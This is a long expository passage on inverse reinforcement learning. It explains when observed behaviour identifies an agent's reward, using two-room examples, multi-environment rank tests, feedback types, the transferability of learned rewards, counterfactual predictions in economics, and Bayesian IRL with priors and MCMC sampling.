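Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between two policies does not depend on which row the learner uses, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. The learner can therefore compare policies using the logarithm of the observed policy in place of the reward. From A, always going to B then earns −0.34 a step, or −3.4 in total, and always staying in A earns −1.24 a step, or −12.4 in total. The difference is 9, the same as under the true reward. The same approach can predict how an agent would behave, and how much value it would gain or lose, if someone removed an option from a menu of treatments.

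They also show how to estimate such quantities with valid confidence intervals, even when a flexible machine-learning model estimates the policy. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n trajectories, and no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

Estimating a whole reward function can be much slower. Belomestny and colleagues study states described by d continuous numbers and find that the squared error of the least-squares reward falls roughly as N^(−2β/(2β + d)), where N is the number of observed steps and β measures how smoothly the Q-function varies with the state. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data when d = 1, but 64 times as much when d = 10. They prove a lower bound with the same rate, so a better algorithm wouldn't help much. Their upper bound excludes the error from estimating the transition probabilities, which they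 treat separately.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. The learner doesn't need to have seen every state. However, they measure the error by how strongly each change in the weights affects the fit. A change that leaves the behaviour the same counts as no error, so the guarantee holds even when the data can't determine all the weights.

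## Which further observations would pin the reward down?

Once a learner knows how often a softmax agent takes each action in each state, more recordings from the same environment can't determine the missing value v(s) for each of the n states. The learner needs to see how an agent with the same reward behaves under different conditions, or it needs another kind of evidence, such as answers to questions.

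### A second discount factor

In the two rooms, a softmax agent with rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B goes to B with probability 0.71. If rewards can depend on the action, this behaviour also fits the true reward shaped by a potential of 0 in A and any number x in B:

| Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9x | 1 − 0.1x | 1 − x |

Setting x = 10 gives the anchored reward from the previous section. When the agent's discount factor is 0.9, its behaviour cannot reveal x.

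Suppose the learner also sees the agent act with a discount factor of 0.5. Shaping cancels out only if it uses the agent's own discount factor. The reward for ending a step in B contains 0.9x, but only 0.5x would cancel, so 0.4x is left over and the log-odds of going to B are 0.5 + 0.4x. If the agent goes to B 62% of the time, the log-odds are 0.5, so x must be 0. Under the anchored reward, the agent would go to B 99% of the time at this discount factor.

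Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Each environment gives one formula for the reward, with its own unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal removes the reward and leaves nk equations in 2n unknowns, where k is the number of actions. Whether the equations have a unique solution, apart from constants, depends on this one:

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a

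The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Constant functions w and w̃ of the right sizes always solve the equation. If the equation has no solution in which both functions vary with the state, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. If no reward fits both policies, one of the learner's assumptions is wrong.

### A second environment

The discount factor can stay the same if the transition probabilities change enough. Suppose someone locks the door of room A, so that both actions leave the agent there. The log-odds of choosing "move" are then 0.9x. The agent chooses each action half the time, so x is again 0.

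Some changes don't help identify the reward. In the earlier example of an agent that must return to a hall after each visit to A or B, observing the agent under a second discount factor wouldn't reveal how much it likes the hall. The learner would have to see what the agent does when it is free to stay there.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the equation into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where the numbers 1 and 2 refer to the two environments. They then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

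rank of the stacked matrix = 2n − 1

The rank is the number of independent columns. The matrix has 2n columns, but the required rank is 2n − 1 because behaviour can never reveal the constant in the reward. For the two rooms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the rank is 3, as required.

In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, which is just enough. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed. The model's state combined 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and the two environments differed in how much productivity fluctuated.

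The reason is that the firm can't influence its productivity. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves on its own, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. For example, no action changes the weather, so a reward that is 5 lower on rainy days leads to the same choices as one that ignores rain, and the learner can't tell whether the agent minds rain.

Knowing more about the form of the reward can make up for this. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two environments were enough to recover the weights exactly. The assumption also ruled out adding a constant to the reward, because no weighted sum of these three features is the same in every state.

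### Do people provide such data?

The method needs two known discount factors, but a person's discount factor is usually unknown. Suppose the learner assumes that the less patient agent has a discount factor of 0.8 when it is really 0.5. It then solves 0.8 + 0.1x = 0.5, gets x = −3, and concludes that moving to B is worth −2.7 to the agent and leaving B is worth 4, although the agent doesn't care about moving at all. The closer together the two assumed factors are, the more they magnify such an error. If the method uses two people with different amounts of patience, they may also want different things.

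Changes in the environment are easier to find, since roads close, prices rise and shops move. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt to such changes, and think this especially suits economics, where conditions change all the time. But the expert has to know about the change. A commuter who keeps taking the old route after a shortcut opens may prefer it, or may not know about the shortcut.

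The learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. To allow for this, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix (a measure of how far it is from losing rank) to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in the estimated matrices.

### Letting the learner choose the environments

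An experimenter can change the environment instead of waiting for it to change. Amin and Singh consider a learner that can choose any transition probabilities and then see the agent's optimal policy. The learner first looks for the best and worst states by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates.

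The learner then offers gambles. Suppose the worst room, A, has a reward of 0, the best room, B, has a reward of 1, and a third room, C, has a reward of 0.3. In C, one button keeps the agent there for ever and the other sends it permanently to A or B with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 per step, so the agent takes it. If the learner lowers the chance of B to a quarter, the agent stays, so the learner can infer that C's reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further gamble halves this range, and the learner can test every state at the same time.

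With d states and a tolerated error of ε, the number of experiments needed is on the order of log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of one thousandth, about two dozen are enough. The experiments do not determine the scale or level of the reward, or whether the agent is indifferent to everything.

Amin and Singh call it "unrealistic" to assume that a learner can change the environment in any way it likes. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. When only some environments are available, they propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to remove the most volume from the set of feasible rewards. If the best possible strategy removes a certain volume with n experiments, this method gets within ε of that volume with n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the set's initial volume. In their example, an agent takes the shortest route to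 square x. When a maze puts x at least 11 steps away and square y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it also values y.

### Learning from mistakes

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for the same person in one task after another. In each task, the person's reward is the sum of a known part and an unknown part that never changes. If the task is parking a car, for example, the known part might reward getting into the space, and the unknown part might reward courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbours.

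A learner that can choose the tasks needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. In the two rooms, it could offer a known bonus for each step in A. The agent stays in B while the bonus is below 1 and leaves when it is above 1, so the learner can find the difference between the rooms by adjusting the bonus. Because the size of the bonus is known, it also sets the scale of the reward, and only an additive constant remains unknown.

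Usually the learner has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues let it propose a policy for each one. If the policy loses more than ε per step, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right policy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the rewards still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. A demonstration that corrects a mistake rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left and continues. The volume shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, which limits the number of mistakes to

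2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

where d is now the number of states minus one. With ε = 0.1, this allows 14 mistakes in the two rooms and about 1,065 in a world with 11 states. No method can avoid a number of mistakes of the order of d log(1/ε) in the worst case. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, the guarantee weakens to roughly d²/ε² mistakes, ignoring logarithms.

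The bound limits the learner's mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner ever finds the reward. If every task is the same, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning anything more about what the person wants. It knows the unknown reward to within ε only when no possible task could cause it to make a mistake.

The person also has the demanding job of checking every policy and noticing when it is bad. That seems feasible for parking a car but much less so for a long plan whose faults show up late.

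### A demonstrator who wants to teach

So far the demonstrator has ignored the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the two as players in a game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward. Because only the human knows what that reward is, the human has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn it.

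They give an example with paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more:

| Human makes | Reward | Robot then makes | Reward | Total |
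|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

Making two staples would be best for someone working alone, but the robot would infer a much stronger preference for staples than the human has. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 but gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. Making one of each is best for the human whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Acting optimally in isolation is therefore not always the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects the human to act that way.

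Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a grid with several rewarding areas. A demonstrator acting for itself went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately. The teacher was a program that had access to how the robot would interpret demonstrations.

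The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. The learner can also misunderstand the teacher. If a teacher in room B steps into room A to show that it isn't so bad, a learner that expects optimal behaviour will conclude that the two rooms are equally good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work. Amin and colleagues point out that cooperation within a single environment doesn't remove the basic ambiguity about the reward.

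### Comparisons

A person can also answer questions about situations that never arise. In the two rooms, the agent's behaviour leaves x unknown partly because the agent never chooses where to start. So the learner could ask it to compare two trajectories:

- Starting in A and going straight to B is worth 9, whatever x is.
- Starting in B, spending one step in A and then returning is worth 9.1 − x.

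If the agent prefers the second, x is less than 0.1. If it also prefers starting in A to starting in B and spending two steps away, which is worth 8.29 − x, then x is greater than −0.71. These two answers narrow x from any number to a range of width 0.81. Comparing trajectories that start in the same room would not have narrowed it, because shaping changes both totals by the same amount.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe each piece of feedback as the set of rewards that fit it. The feasible reward set contains the rewards common to all these sets, so additional correct feedback can only shrink it. They also warn that more feedback may not be available.

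The most useful type of feedback depends on how much the learner can get. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With five of each, demonstrations rule out the most candidate rewards, because one demonstration implies that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most, because they can also rank trajectories that a good demonstrator would never choose. But Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity. Their method therefore selects environments that complement each other, then the feedback to give in each. Policies learned this way lost much less reward in new environments than policies learned from the same amount of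 feedback spread evenly.

Each type of feedback needs its own behavioural model. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. They assume, for instance, that a supervisor becomes more likely to stop a robot as its mistakes add up. Combining the types gave better results than using any one alone, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. But the feedback was simulated, and a real supervisor who stopped the robot for an unrelated reason, such as to answer the phone, would mislead the learner. A newer proposal, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), lets a person correct a robot by moving things in the scene as well as by pushing the robot.

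Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use comparisons and demonstrations to learn what each of several values means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. In one simulation, agents choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The weights are hard to learn there because the values are correlated. If the fastest route is nearly always the most comfortable one too, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether they care about speed or comfort.

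### Instructions

A learner can use language to work out which features matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop, a table and a person. A demonstration that curves around the laptop might mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person or move in curves. The instruction "Stay away from my laptop" shows that the first interpretation is correct.

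Their method uses a language model to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to the instruction. It then penalises the learned reward for changing when any of the others change. If the instruction is just "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. In simulation and on a real robot, the method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language with IRL, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

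Like the three features in the model of the firm, an instruction reduces the number of rewards the learner has to consider, but it can mislead the learner if it leaves out something important. Hwang told Shipps (2026), in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, that the method can help when people don't mention things that matter, such as a laptop in the way of a robot fetching a snack. The simulations are a limited test of this, since every preference in them combined the same five features, such as the distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug.

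## When does it matter which of the possible rewards is the true one?

Suppose there are two agents in the two rooms. The first gets a reward of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B, and the second gets −0.8 in A and −0.3 in B. Both prefer B by 0.5, so they behave identically, and no amount of watching would tell them apart. If they act optimally, they go to B and stay there. If they are softmax agents with a temperature of 1, each is in B at the next step with probability 0.61.

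The two reward functions lead to different behaviour if each room has an exit that ends the episode and is worth 0. Staying in B forever is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 under the first reward function and −0.3 × 10 = −3 under the second. An optimal agent with the first reward function still goes to B and stays there, while one with the second leaves at the first opportunity. A learner that watched the second agent before the exits existed, and happened to infer the first reward function, would stay in B even though leaving is better under that agent's true reward function.

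The two reward functions differ only by a constant, 1.1. Without an exit, this didn't change which policy was best, because every policy went on forever and the constant added 1.1 × 10 = 11 to the total of each. With an exit, it adds 11 if the agent never leaves, but only 1.1 if it leaves after one step. Raising every reward therefore favours staying, and lowering them favours leaving. The constant would still make no difference to the choice if the agent kept receiving it after leaving, but the exit is always worth 0.

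### What each use can tolerate

Whether the learner needs to know the constant depends on what it wants to do with the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise, building on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, an earlier paper by Skalse and others. Their framework covers anything that one can compute from a reward function R, such as the agent's policy, the best policy for a new environment or a ranking of all policies. If f(R) is what the learner observes, it can't distinguish two reward functions with the same f(R). If g(R) is what the learner needs, it doesn't have to distinguish two reward functions with the same g(R). So the observations are enough exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

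f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the two rooms, if rewards depend only on the state, the reward functions that fit a softmax agent's behaviour lie on a diagonal line in the plane of R(A) and R(B). The same room is better at every point on that line, and the learner needs to know only which room that is to plan in the same rooms. But for an agent that prefers B, the decision to leave through the exit depends on the sign of R(B), which is positive at some points on the line and negative at others. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because every reward function on the line fits the learner's observations equally well.

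If rewards can also depend on the action, the observations are enough for some uses and not for others:

| Use | Watching an optimal agent | Watching a softmax agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour in the same rooms | Enough | Enough |
| Find a best policy for the same rooms | Enough if the agent shows every optimal action | Enough |
| Rank all policies for the same rooms | Not enough | Enough |
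| Decide whether to take a new exit | Not enough | Not enough |
| Say whether the agent enjoys going from A to B | Not enough | Not enough |

Without the condition in the second row, equal rewards would also fit the behaviour, and a learner that chose them would have no reason to leave A.

The third row matters when the best policy isn't available. The earlier penalty of 8 for each move leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it lowers the value of shuttling between the rooms, starting in A, from 4.74 to −75.26. Staying in A is still worth 0. An apprentice that can't stay in B has to choose between shuttling and staying in A, and it can't learn which is better by watching an optimal agent.

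Describing an agent's preferences may require knowing more about its reward than planning does, depending on which preferences are described. If rewards depend only on the state, both agents in the exit example prefer B to A, but only the first would rather be in B than gone.

### When the environment changes

Skalse and Abate also prove discouraging results about using a learned reward in a new environment. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the present state and the action. In the original rooms, choosing "stay" in A never leads to B, so the reward for that outcome has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Suppose a fault makes "stay" lead from A to B one time in a hundred. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 for that outcome both fit everything the agent did before the fault. With the first, the agent's best plan is now to keep choosing "stay" in A, while with the second it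 should go straight to B.

The same problem arises for any change in the transition probabilities, however small, whether the demonstrator is optimal or a softmax agent. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. After any such change, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

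A change in the discount factor has the same effect, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. For example, suppose the reward is 0 for staying in A, −9 for moving to B, 2 for staying in B and 11 for leaving it. This is the original reward shaped by a potential of −10 in B, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the best policy is still to go to B and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best policy under the shaped reward is to go to A and stay there, while under the original reward it is still to go to B.

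These results allow rewards of any size, which is why a fault that occurs one time in a hundred can matter so much. If the learner knows that every reward lies between −1 and 1, the fault can change the expected reward for choosing "stay" by at most 0.02. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that, if rewards are limited in size, a reward learned accurately from a single softmax agent loses little value in any environment similar enough to the agent's own.

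### Predictions that don't need the true reward

In economics, the change is often a new tax or subsidy. Rawat and Rust recount Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that models of people's preferences predict the effects of such changes better than summaries of their behaviour do. People adapt when the rules change, so a pattern in their past behaviour may not last. But if many reward functions fit the same choices, it isn't obvious that inferring one of them helps.

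*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that it sometimes matters which reward is the true one. In the paper's terms, a prediction about new conditions is "identified" if every reward function that fits the data leads to it. Suppose a softmax agent goes to B with probability 0.71, and the learner is considering two reward functions. The true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. The anchored reward is 9 for moving from A to B, −9 for moving back and 0 for staying.

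First, suppose someone charges a toll of 1 for every move. Both reward functions then predict that the agent will leave A with probability 0.60 and stay in B with probability 0.92. They agree because the toll subtracts the same known amount from both, so they still differ only by potential shaping.

If a subsidy replaces the toll and doubles whatever the agent gets for moving from A to B, the agent's behaviour doesn't change under the true reward, because twice 0 is still 0. Under the anchored reward, the payment rises from 9 to 18, and the agent is predicted to leave A 99% of the time and B 98% of the time, going back and forth to collect the subsidy.

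The general condition starts from the fact that the rewards for one reference action, J, determine all the others:

R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

R_a lists the reward for action a in every state, and the learner can compute b_a from the observed choices. R_J is the unknown part, the one that an anchor fills in. Suppose the new conditions change each R_a to H_a R_a + g_a, where H_a is a known matrix and g_a is a list of known amounts. The prediction is identified if and only if

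H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every action a

where Ã_a is A_a for the new transition probabilities and discount factor. A toll leaves H_a and H_J equal to the identity matrix and doesn't change A_a, so the condition holds for a toll of any known size. The subsidy doubles one entry of H for "move" and none for "stay", so the condition fails. It also generally fails when the transition probabilities change. Removing an action gives an identified prediction, at least if all the states remain.

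The distinction matters in Rust's well-known 1987 study of when a bus company should replace an engine. If the cost of a replacement can vary with the engine's mileage in an unknown way, the data identify the effect of adding a fixed sum to that cost, but not the effect of raising it by 10%. Rust avoided the problem by assuming that a replacement costs the same at every mileage. Assumptions like this can identify many more predictions, but those predictions are reliable only if the assumptions are correct.

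Kalouptsidi and colleagues find an error much like the shuttling agent's in a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. The firms' entry costs, running costs and the scrap value they get on leaving can't all be inferred from their choices, so economists usually set one of these to zero. If they set running costs to zero, estimated profits are high, and estimated entry costs and scrap values must also be high to match the firms' choices. A subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs then seems to make it profitable for firms to enter and leave repeatedly.

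They also re-examined Scott's 2013 model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops, which assumed that some costs of changing land use were zero. Using land prices as extra evidence, they rejected that assumption. The original and corrected models predict the same response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, because that prediction is identified. But their predictions for a higher cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause, differ even in direction.

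A government could predict perfectly how people will respond to a policy and still be wrong about whether it makes them better off. Suppose someone doubles every reward in the two rooms. Under both the true and the anchored rewards, the agent will go to B with probability 0.86. But an agent that starts in B gains 8.1 under the true reward (including the entropy bonus) and loses 1.9 under the anchored one.

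Only a narrow set of predictions is fully identified, but the learner may still be able to give a range for others. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study how much one can learn about these in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In the two-room example, two comparisons between trajectories showed that x, the unknown potential of B, was between −0.71 and 0.1. If someone locks the door of A, the log-odds of choosing "move" there are 0.9x, so the learner can predict that the agent will choose "move" between 35% and 52% of the time.

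### Planning for one particular environment

A learner can determine the agent's reward up to a constant by watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments, but it may need less information to plan for one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour in environments 1 and 2 also gives the right policy in environment 3. This happens exactly when the learner would learn nothing more about the reward by watching the agent in environment 3.

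To test for this, they extend the matrix from their test for full identification to include environment 3. This adds n unknowns, the value of each of the n states in the new environment. The reward transfers if and only if

rank with environment 3 − rank without it = n

A bigger increase would mean that the third environment also provides information about the reward, so some reward functions that fit the first two must fail in the third.

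The firm whose actions couldn't affect its productivity passes this test, although its reward isn't identifiable. Rolland and colleagues observed the firm in two environments, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, and could predict its behaviour when the size was 0.6. Similarly, a learner doesn't need to know how much an agent dislikes rain unless the agent can do something about it, such as move to a drier town.

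They found something similar on a grid where random winds pushed the agent around. Data from four agents, each facing a different mix of wind directions, were enough to plan for any other mix. Data from more agents added nothing, and the reward remained unidentified.

### How much can a transferred reward lose?

Tests based on rank assume that the learner knows the agents' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what can go wrong with limited data, using an example that fits the two rooms. In the first environment, the agent ends up in A with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, it ends up in A with probability 0.25, except that one button in A raises this to, say, 0.26. This pair of environments passes the test for full identification. But a softmax agent with a reward of 1 in B presses that button 49.8% of the time, and one with a reward of −1 in B presses it 50.2%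 of the time. The learner would have to see over 100,000 choices in A to tell the two agents apart reliably. If it picks the wrong reward and then acts as a softmax agent in the original rooms, it goes to B 29% of the time instead of 71%.

Instead of the rank, they use an angle. In each environment, the shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their subspaces have only the constants in common. The angle θ (the second "principal angle") measures how far they are from sharing anything else. Suppose each agent's policy falls short of the best one under the learned reward by at most ε̂. A policy computed from the learned reward then loses at most

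ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, in any environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the problem, including how randomly the agents choose. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound about four times as large.

The bound is far too loose to use as an estimate. For the two rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 1, its explicit version multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁶. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the bound as a worst-case guarantee and leave open when its constants can be improved.

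Their experiments support the idea that the angle matters. They learned a reward from two agents on a windy grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. They then used it in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each button had a different button's effect. The reward worked better in both new settings when the original winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two original environments less alike.

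## How does Bayesian inference turn trajectories into a distribution over rewards?

A learner that can't determine the reward can choose one candidate or keep the whole feasible reward set. Bayesian inference keeps the whole set and assigns each reward in it a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced this approach to IRL in 2007, motivate it with a four-state example, with states s₀ to s₃. In s₁, the agent's action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. All other actions are deterministic, and the agent keeps trying to return to s₁. Its behaviour could be explained by a high reward in s₁, or by a high reward in s₂ or s₃, which it has a chance of reaching from s₁.

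### From prior to posterior

The learner starts with a prior, P(R), which gives the probability of each reward function before it has seen any behaviour. It then observes a list O of states and the agent's actions in them. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is the probability of each reward function in light of the observations:

P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / P(O)

The likelihood, P(O | R), is the probability that an agent with reward R would act as observed, so it depends on the behavioural model. Because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's policy stays the same, they can multiply the probabilities of its separate actions:

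P(O | R) = (1/Z) exp( α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R) )

Q* is the value of taking action aᵢ now and acting optimally afterwards. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. α measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. It is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and very large for one that is nearly optimal. Ramachandran and Amir treat α as known, whereas *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) puts a prior on how well the agent acts.

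The calculation is easiest for a perfectly optimal agent. In the two rooms, suppose the learner initially considers every pair of rewards (R(A), R(B)) between −1 and 1 equally likely. These pairs form a square. When the agent moves from A to B, the learner can rule out every pair with R(B) < R(A), which removes half the square. The other half is a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and every point in it is equally likely. The posterior mean is the average of the corners, (−1/3, 1/3). The probability that A has a positive reward falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Watching the agent stay in B for another thousand steps doesn't change the posterior, because an optimal agent would stay there under every reward in the triangle.

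If the agent makes mistakes, the learner has to weigh the rewards instead of ruling them out. With α = 1, the log-odds that the agent goes to B next are 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)), as in the earlier softmax example. After one move to B, the probability that B is better is 0.64, and the expected difference between the rewards is 0.27. After ten actions that all lead to B, the probability is 0.99 and the expected difference is 1.25. This difference is larger than the 0.67 in the triangle because an error-prone agent that never goes to A probably has a strong preference.

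### What each prior expresses

Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating the rewards of different states as independent when the learner has no other information. The distribution for each state then depends on the kind of problem. The last column below gives the mean rewards in A and B after an optimal agent has gone to B:

| Prior for each state | Belief it expresses | Posterior mean (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
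| Uniform from −1 to 1 | Any reward in the range is as likely as any other | (−0.33, 0.33) |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Most rewards are near zero, and very large ones are extremely rare | (−0.56, 0.56) |
| Laplace, average size 1 | Most rewards are very close to zero, but a few may be large | (−0.75, 0.75) |
| Beta from 0 to 1, with peaks at both ends | States are either goals or nearly worthless | (0.30, 0.70) |

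The Gaussian and Laplace priors differ in how they treat large rewards. The Laplace prior depends on the sum of the absolute values, so a reward of 2 in one state and 0 in another is as probable as a reward of 1 in each. The Gaussian prior depends on the sum of the squares, which makes the even split e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the uneven one.

Ramachandran and Amir also mention a uniform prior with no limits, which avoids having to set a maximum reward. In the two-room example, this prior leaves an infinite half-plane of equally likely rewards, so the distribution has no mean.

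Sometimes the learner knows that certain states have related rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's example is an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. The state is a list of facts, such as where the agent is, whether it has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. They express this with an Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets:

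P(R) ∝ exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s) )

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. A negative J makes neighbours likely to have similar rewards, while H makes all rewards tend to be higher or lower. For example, if J = −0.5, H = 0 and two neighbouring states can each have a reward of 1 or −1, their rewards match with probability 0.73.

### The prior in Ng and Russell's program

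Ng and Russell's linear program maximizes the lead in value of the observed actions over the next-best ones, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that, if the agent is optimal and the learner knows its whole policy, this program returns the most probable reward under the Laplace prior.

Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior. For a Laplace prior with scale 2σ, the log-prior is −Σ|R(s)|/(2σ), which is Ng and Russell's penalty. If the log-likelihood is α times the lead, then the most probable reward is the one the program chooses with λ = 1/(2σα). So the preference for rewards that are mostly zero, which Ng and Russell called a natural heuristic, amounts to a belief about what agents want. In the two rooms example, the program returns zero for both rooms when λ is above 2. In Bayesian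 terms, the prior then favours small rewards too strongly for the agent's behaviour to outweigh it.

The theorem needs some care, because Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood uses the value of the observed action, not its lead over the other actions. Ramachandran and Amir omit the proof for lack of space. If we treat Z as a constant, as they do, then under a weak Laplace prior the most probable reward is 1 in both rooms, whereas Ng and Russell's program gives −1 in A and 1 in B.

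*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) recasts several other methods in the same way, using a different likelihood for each. Maximum-entropy IRL, Syed and Schapire's game, and the version of Ng and Russell's method that works from sampled trajectories all correspond to a uniform prior.

### Walking through the space of rewards

With more than a few states, nobody can draw the posterior or calculate its mean exactly. Ramachandran and Amir instead estimate it with a random walk, PolicyWalk, which visits each reward function about as often as its posterior probability warrants. This is an example of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from complicated distributions. The walk takes place on a grid of possible reward functions:

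1. Pick a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, update the policy.
4. Move to the new reward function with a probability equal to its posterior divided by that of the old one, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
5. Return to step 2.

The average of the reward functions the walk visits estimates the posterior mean. In the triangle example, the walk accepts every step that stays inside the triangle and rejects every step that leaves it, so the average approaches (−1/3, 1/3).

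Step 3 saves much of the computation. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards, so they are easy to compute. The optimal policy usually stays the same after a small step, and when it does change, a few rounds of policy iteration normally update it.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, the walk gets within ε of the posterior after on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Although they say this is no real restriction because the rewards can be multiplied by a constant afterwards, it limits the theorem to agents whose choices become more and more random as the number of states grows. This is because dividing every reward by N while keeping α the same has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing α by N. Without the restriction, the bound contains a factor of exp(4αN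 R_max/(1 − γ)), which is more than 10¹⁷⁰ for ten states, α = 1, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

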